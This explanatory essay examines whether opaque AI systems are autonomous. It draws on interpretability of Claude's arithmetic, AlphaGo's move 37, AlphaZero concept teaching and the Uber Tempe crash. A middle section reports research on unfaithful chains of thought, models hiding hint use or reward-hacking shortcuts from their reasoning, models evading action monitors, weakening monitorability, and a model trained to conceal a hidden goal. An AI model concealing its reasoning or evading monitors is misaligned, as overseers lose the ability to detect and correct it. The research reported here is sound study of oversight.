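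Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could magnify a change in its input, and got limits between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together, these limits would allow a change in the image to grow up to about 790,000 times. The true figure may be far lower, but a limit this loose doesn't help us decide whether to trust the network.

### Could testing replace understanding?

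Developers can measure how often a system makes mistakes under ordinary conditions, as long as their tests resemble those conditions. They can then compare the result with human performance, without understanding the network.

Testing is much weaker evidence that no dangerous input exists. Random tests are likely to miss adversarial examples. A deliberate search works better, and the usual methods use the network's weights without requiring anyone to know what they mean. But a search may find nothing because it was done poorly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flaws in the tests can invalidate claims of robustness.

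The problem is harder for general-purpose models. In a chapter from about 2019, Wheeler observes that no single network performed well across many tasks. DeepMind had used one design to learn 49 Atari games, but had to retrain it from scratch for each game. This is no longer a good reason for hesitation, because one language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about photographs, but that breadth makes it harder to test. Rando and colleagues note that an image classifier has a clear task and definition of error, whereas a language model can receive almost any text and people may disagree about whether its answer is harmful. They add that people still find many of the best attacks by hand, so an automatic search is even less conclusive.

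Wheeler's argument is a reason to be careful about handing over control, but a misclassification does not make a network more autonomous. If an attacker alters a photograph so that a network classifies it as an ostrich, the developers lose control of that output and the attacker gains it. The developers' loss should therefore not count as autonomy for the network under the control argument.

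## A language model adds 36 and 59: what it does and what it says it does

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, which they can't do with an image network. If its replies were reliable, there would be much less need to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described a different method.

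### Two paths to 95

The model works on the sum along several paths of features at the same time. One path estimates the sum's size. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results favour 95.

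The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate from 91 to 99, including 92, is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. Neither path carries a one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that describes the method, also reports a path of medium precision between these two.

The model needs the feature for the pair "6 and 9" because no single feature can go straight from the digits to "the sum ends in 5". Like a neuron, a feature adds up weighted inputs and is active if the total is high enough. Write s(6, 9) for the total when the last digits are 6 and 9. Each digit makes its own contribution to the total, so

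s(6, 9) + s(7, 8) = s(6, 8) + s(7, 9)

A feature for "ends in 5" would need a high total for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But then the total for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9 would also be high, and the feature would wrongly respond to at least one of them. For the same reason, a single neuron cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. The model therefore has separate features for pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and a later feature that any of these pairs can activate. In effect, it has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

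The network that adds modulo 113 also combines several partial answers, but it uses circles to do so. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a similar method in language models, with separate calculations for the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as high- and low-precision versions of this method, so this may be another calculation that has been described in two ways.

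### How researchers make an attribution graph

These paths come from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt. Its arrows show how strongly each feature affected the others.

1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's neurons with features that people can read. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what the neurons will put out from what they take in, so it can stand in for them. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.
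2. **Correct its errors.** The replacement never matches the original perfectly. For the prompt under study, the researchers add whatever is missing at each layer, as "error nodes". The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
3. **Freeze attention.** They record how the original model's attention moved information between tokens on this prompt, and hold that pattern fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation times a fixed weight.
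4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program keeps the parts with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explanation.
5. **Label and group.** People work out what each remaining feature responds to and group similar ones by hand. For sums, the researchers could run every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

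A pruned graph is already a summary, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The account with two or three paths simplifies it further.

### Changing the model to test the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They reversed the activations of one group of features at a time and looked at how this affected later features and the answer.

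| Features that the researchers suppressed | Effect on the answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| The pair "6 and 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 fits the graph if the model used 9 twice, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the estimate still supplies the first digit, 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence for separate paths is stronger, because suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path.

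The feature for "6 and 9" is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model wrote 1998. This makes it much less likely that the feature is an artefact of one prompt.

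### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Freezing attention causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that a feature marking B as correct led the model to write "B", but not how the model had picked out 1945, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another.

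The replacement model can also work differently from the original. Researchers tested a replacement for a smaller model on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Before any correction for errors, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts. Changing one feature had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects differed more in later layers.

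Labels are uncertain even for arithmetic. When the researchers had looked only at ordinary text, they thought the feature for "6 and 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They could correct this because they could list all 10,000 sums and test the features on every one. Anthropic has since released tools that let other researchers make these graphs.

### The model's own account

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added the numbers, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to carrying.

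"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, and it learned to do sums because correct answers lowered its loss. Neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

This example covers only one sum and one question. People can also ask "How did you get that?" when they want a justification, and carrying the one does show why 95 is right. The graph is incomplete too, so the model might also carry the one in a part of the computation that nobody can interpret. But suppressing the two paths changed the answer in roughly the ways the graph implied, and the model mentioned neither the estimate nor the separate calculation of the last digit.

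### Reasoning written before the answer

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the words it has written become input for the words that follow. The written steps can therefore be part of how it reaches the answer, unlike an explanation given afterward. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check whether the steps did play a part.

On one problem the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as it had written. On another it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a third case, the prompt included an answer of 4 that a person had supposedly worked out by hand. The model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5 to give the cosine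 as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. The same method did not change its answer on the square root problem.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models leave out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

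A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that the influence was absent. However, the tests used questions that a model could often answer in a few steps, and a model may have to write down its reasoning for tasks that take many steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why the model gave an answer) from questions about process (which steps it took). A model that has to write down its steps could still leave out why it chose them.

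Chains of thought are still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that reading them can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only what a model does. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it lets through. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring chains of thought but call the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

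### Less of the reasoning is on the page

By late 2026, there was good evidence of this fragility. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

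One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Little was at stake when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without written steps, but unwritten reasoning that would take a strong student 40 minutes could include a choice that people would want to see.

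This ability seems to come with general improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the purpose of the initial training is to improve prediction.

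Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models mostly failed to reason in a particular way when told to, which suggested that they would also find it hard to hide their reasoning. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI's report gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Better control may also not translate directly into concealment. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between controlling a chain of thought and being hard to monitor varied with the task and the test.

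A training error at Google showed how developers can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google had penalised signs of such shortcuts, and in one small training run the penalty mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Anyone who had read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

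In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google did not use the affected run in any released model.

Training can also make chains of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for chains of thought that carried information about their final output. This improved monitoring of three models after other kinds of training had made their reasoning less informative, and it also helped with models without such damage. It is unclear whether the method would offset the other trends. According to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

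Monitors can check a model's actions instead, but AISI found that, in simulated tests with weak safeguards, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier models did. The most elaborate attempts still almost always triggered an alert.

### Finding a goal that the model does not mention

If models' own accounts become less informative, people will depend more on inspecting their internals. Lindsey and colleagues inspected a model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to write answers that fit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning this, so it did not disclose its motives when people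 asked.

The model went on to satisfy reward models' preferences it had only read about. After writing a poem, for example, it would often add a second verse about having written the first. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these preferences that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only one case when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

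This case bears on the evidence argument because the system's own account concealed a goal that inspection revealed. But other researchers had put the goal there, and the researchers inspecting the system knew what it was before they started. Lindsey and colleagues say their method is quite likely to miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing should reassure people only a little.

### Can a model notice its own states?

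One of Boden's dimensions of autonomy is how far an agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. A system that describes carrying when it did not carry has, at best, limited access to those mechanisms.

A model might have better access to its own internal processes in other cases. This is difficult to test, because a model can often describe itself plausibly by repeating what people have written about models. Jack Lindsey avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), another study from Anthropic. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The text of the conversation contained no clues to the answer.

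When Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. So the model's reports sometimes depend on its internal state, but not reliably.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason with no sign of doubt. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer apparently depended on the model's internal activations.

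### People misdescribe themselves too

Humans do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Psychologists call sincere but made-up explanations confabulation.

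Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. Outsiders who only heard about the situation tended to give the same explanations. Claude's explanation that it carried the one fits this description well, because most people would guess it without knowing anything about Claude.

People also misdescribe their own processing, so if doing so ruled out autonomy, people would not be autonomous. Boden's dimensions of autonomy are matters of degree, so she need not conclude that people or language models lack autonomy because they misdescribe their processing.

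The comparison is limited, because Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own plans better than an observer does, even though they know little about how their minds produce a judgement. Full autonomy depends on plans, so it matters little that a person cannot explain how they add two numbers, as long as they know what they are trying to do and can reconsider it.

Language models form plans, at least on a small scale. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues added features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a second line that ended with that word. A model that could accurately report and revise plans like these would do better on Boden's third dimension than one that could explain its arithmetic.

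## AlphaGo's move 37: does an unexplained choice belong to the machine?

The best-known unexplained choice by a machine is a move in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players usually make this kind of move on the third or fourth line, because on the fifth it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

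One commentator thought move 37 was a mistake, and Lee Sedol took nearly 15 minutes to reply, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from the match. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

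Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" until this move convinced him that the program was creative. The stronger claim in the origin argument is that the move was AlphaGo's own if nobody could explain it from what people had put into the program.

### How AlphaGo chose the move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo from shortly before the match. This version combined two main networks with a search through possible continuations.

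The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between people until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. The researchers then made a copy and improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Its training data were another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself.

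A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can check every continuation. AlphaGo's search instead runs many simulations. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value so far + bonus
bonus ∝ (probability from the policy network) / (1 + number of earlier visits)

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also quickly plays the game to the end with a simpler program. It combines the two results and updates the average value of every move that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move the search visited most often.

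The probabilities in the bonus come from the network that imitates people. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and his colleagues found that this worked better than using the stronger copy trained through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. After the second game, Silver looked up move 37 and found that the network had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. This was not an estimate of how good the move was.

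An invented example shows how the search can still choose such an unlikely move. Suppose a conventional move has a probability of 0.5 and a rare move has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The conventional move's bonus starts out 5,000 times as large, so the search tries it first. But that bonus shrinks with every visit, and after 4,999 visits it is no larger than the bonus for the still untried rare move. Once the search tries the rare move, the average values matter more than the bonuses. If the rare move averages 0.55 and the conventional one 0.50, the search will keep returning to the rare move until it is the most visited.

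Silver could therefore partly explain move 37. People would hardly ever play it, but the search found that it led to good positions. A Go player would also want to know what made those positions good, but the value network outputs only a number.

### From Lovelace to the Lovelace Test

The origin argument began as an answer to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, notes that Alan Turing turned this into the question of whether a machine can ever surprise people.

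Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines surprised him all the time. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from seeds planted by their teachers. Later in the paper he proposed training a machine as one teaches a child, and remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. This is a good description of how developers train networks today. But Turing did not treat the teacher's ignorance as a sign of intelligence, since he thought that most programs people might put into a machine would do things that made no sense at all.

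Ten years later, two pioneers of computing disagreed about the same question in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

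Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the idea into a formal test in 2001. An artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

1. A produces an output o.
2. A's producing o is the result of processes that A can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error.
3. H cannot explain how A produced o, and neither could anyone else with H's knowledge and resources.

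The second condition excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes the example of a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a car's spare tyre to the bumper. Even if designers loved the result, the robot would not have originated a new kind of car. The third condition requires more than surprise. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks points out that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, and that the test depends on whether the programmer can explain them in hindsight.

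Bringsjord and colleagues proposed this as a test for minds. A Vice article calls it a test of "genuine autonomous intelligence", which makes it similar to the origin argument.

### Do people reason this way?

Murphy and Largacha-Martínez (2024), in *Black Boxes that Curtail Human Flourishing are no Longer Available for Use*, suspect that many people treat an unexplained choice as the machine's own. They argue that calling algorithms black boxes puts them beyond human scrutiny and gives them a "patina of autonomy". Lee's change of mind seems to fit, since a move he did not expect made AlphaGo look like more than a machine. But the paper's argument is philosophical and is not based on a survey.

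Research with members of the public gives the idea less support. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants heard an introduction to machine learning, including deep learning, and to the trade-offs between accuracy and transparency. They then discussed systems for tasks such as diagnosing strokes and screening job applicants, some of which were more accurate and others easier to explain, appeal against or oversee.

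The participants mostly thought that AI applies rigid criteria and is good at mechanical tasks, but is largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. So people can know that a system is hard to explain and still think of it as a rule-follower. The study was not designed to test whether opacity makes machines seem independent, and discussion groups with 60 people cannot show how common either view is. Surprise may also do more than opacity to make a machine seem independent, and a rejected job application is less surprising than move 37.

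### Who has to be unable to explain it?

On Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. When AlphaGo played move 37, Silver understood it no better than the spectators did. After the game he checked the records and understood it better than they did. Whether a system governs itself shouldn't depend on who is observing it, so a move shouldn't count as the machine's own just because nobody can explain it. Otherwise, move 37 would belong to AlphaGo more from the spectators' point of view than from Silver's.

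The Lovelace Test avoids this by specifying that it is the designer who cannot explain the machine's output. But the meaning of "cannot" is unclear. If it means "cannot yet", the network that adds modulo 113 passed the test only until Nanda and colleagues decoded it.

If "cannot" means "could not, even with unlimited time", it is doubtful that any system passes the test. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone with the resources to build an agent could eventually explain its output, even if the agent learns, by working out what data would have led to it. This may be too optimistic about large networks, whose training history is very hard to reconstruct. But even if a system did pass, nobody could know it, because someone might still explain its output later.

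Riedl's own version of the test drops the condition about explanation. A person asks the system for something such as a story, sets as many requirements as they like, and judges whether the result meets them. The test measures what the system can create, regardless of how well its designers understand it.

### Storms and Geiger counters

Weather shows that surprising behaviour need not be autonomous. Nobody can predict exactly where a thunderstorm will break out three weeks from now, and nobody put the storm into the atmosphere. Yet the atmosphere does not govern itself, and the storm belongs to it only in the sense that it happened there.

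A defender of the origin argument could answer that meteorologists can usually explain a storm afterwards, while the argument is about outputs that nobody can explain. The strictest version would count only outputs that nobody could *ever* explain. Its advantage is that the verdict no longer depends on the observer.

However, some events that nobody can ever explain are plainly not autonomous. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is no reason why a radioactive atom decays at one moment and not another. A program could pick its Go moves by using a Geiger counter to time such decays. It could repeat this process indefinitely, and its designer could never explain why it picked one legal move over another. It would pass the Lovelace Test if "explain" means giving a reason for the particular output. Yet it would have less claim to be in control of its play than AlphaGo does,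 because its moves would have nothing to do with winning.

A more modest defence treats opacity as a clue. If even the designers cannot explain an output, they probably did not put it there, so it probably came from the system. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because people also lose track of things they did put in, as programmers of long computer simulations do. There is better evidence that move 37 came from AlphaGo. Its policy network, which had learned from millions of human moves, gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo was probably not copying people. That evidence comes from looking inside the program, and it would be just as strong if somebody explained the move completely.

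People also make very unlikely moves, so an unlikely move is not enough to distinguish a machine from a person. Google reports that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. The move was Lee's because he was trying to win and found a way to do it. A full account of how his brain found it would not make it any less his.

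### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a choice were the machine's own because people couldn't explain it, it would stop being the machine's own once they learned to. Researchers have come close to testing this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself Go, chess and shogi from only the rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for chess ideas that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles.

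The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. They looked for a direction v, with as few large numbers in it as possible, that was more strongly present at each step of the preferred line:

v · (activations on the preferred line) > v · (activations on a worse line)

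This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept got better at unseen examples after training on a few others. Second, it had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction representing the concept better than patterns from human games could. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

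In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to attack a knight. If the opponent drives it away with a pawn, the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence around the opponent's king. AlphaZero can then give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

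In the study, each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without labels or verbal explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
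| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. This is a large gain for people already among the best in the world, but the evidence is limited. Only four took part, and no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues also accept that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway.

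AlphaZero did not change between the first phase and the last. If its plans had been its own because the grandmasters did not understand them, they would have become less its own as the grandmasters learned. That is hard to believe, which is the clearest reason to reject the origin argument.

One could object that the grandmasters learned to find the moves, which is different from being able to explain them. People can copy a machine without understanding it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professional Go players were trying out AlphaGo's openings although nobody fully understood why they worked. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) describes a teaching tool DeepMind released that year, which shows AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning after each move in 6,000 common openings. Players can see which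 moves the program prefers, but not why.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they got further than this. One of them explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and would be useful if another pawn advanced later. According to a November 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), they do seem to have understood some of the ideas explicitly, but it is difficult to tell how completely. Partial understanding is enough for the objection to the origin argument, because the objection only requires that people came to understand the plans better while the machine stayed the same.

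It is unclear how much of such networks' knowledge people could learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it never saw a human game. But in a different chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that human concepts were much harder to read from the deeper layers, where accuracy fell from as much as 85% to between 50 and 65%. Scientific knowledge may be even harder to teach, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. According to Newsroom America, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. Such solutions would be a serious problem for physics, but they would not show that the computers governed themselves.

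### Describing a machine by its goals

Daniel Dennett's work suggests a better case for saying that move 37 was AlphaGo's. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do, which are from its physics, from its design, or from the goals and information one could reasonably attribute to it. The first two are too slow to be practical for a good chess program. The best way to predict how it will answer a threat to its queen is to assume that it is trying to win and ask what a strong player would do.

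Dennett also thought this kind of description picks out something real. In a later essay, he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, but who would still miss something if they did not see that a phone call, a letter and a nod can all be ways of buying the same shares. Similarly, "AlphaGo is trying to win" describes a pattern across millions of different calculations, and someone who followed each calculation separately could overlook it.

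This is a good reason to say that AlphaGo chose move 37 in order to win, but the reason does not depend on the program being hard to interpret. The same kind of description works for a simple chess program that its author understands completely. And if the Martians would miss the pattern despite knowing all the physics, then the pattern would still exist after someone explained every step of AlphaGo's calculation. Dennett's view therefore supports the conclusion that the move was in some sense AlphaGo's, but not the premise that it was AlphaGo's because nobody could explain it.

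How far such a choice belongs to the machine depends on where its goal came from. DeepMind chose to reward wins and penalise losses. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver called AlphaZero's insights creative because people had not given them to it, but he also said that such systems learn how to achieve "the goals we set". So Wiener was right that a machine can find methods beyond its designers' abilities, and Samuel was right that its aims can still derive from theirs. AlphaZero's bishop detour is an example of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, because weakening the king's defence mattered only as a step towards winning.

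During the match, AlphaGo ran on its own. A member of the team placed its stones on the board, and the other researchers could only watch. AlphaGo therefore had operational autonomy over its moves, and would have had just as much if Silver had been able to explain every move. It did not have full autonomy, because it could not reconsider whether to play Go or whether to try to win.

Hassabis distinguishes finding a new strategy, as AlphaGo did, from "true original invention", which he thinks would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Such a game would be far more original than move 37, but a system could invent it simply because somebody asked it to, so the invention would not show that the system had goals of its own.

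## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe: control, prediction and blame

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol without supervision, but its mistakes could only lose a game. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

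The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash is a good test of the control argument, the claim that a system is autonomous to the extent that people cannot foresee or correct what it does.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects in that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. The software had no goal for objects classed as "other", so it treated them as standing still.

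Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's path and, a tenth of a second later, 5.86 metres from it. Together, the two positions show that she is moving towards the path at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about 4.2 seconds, but the second position alone doesn't show whether she is moving.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
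|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
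| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

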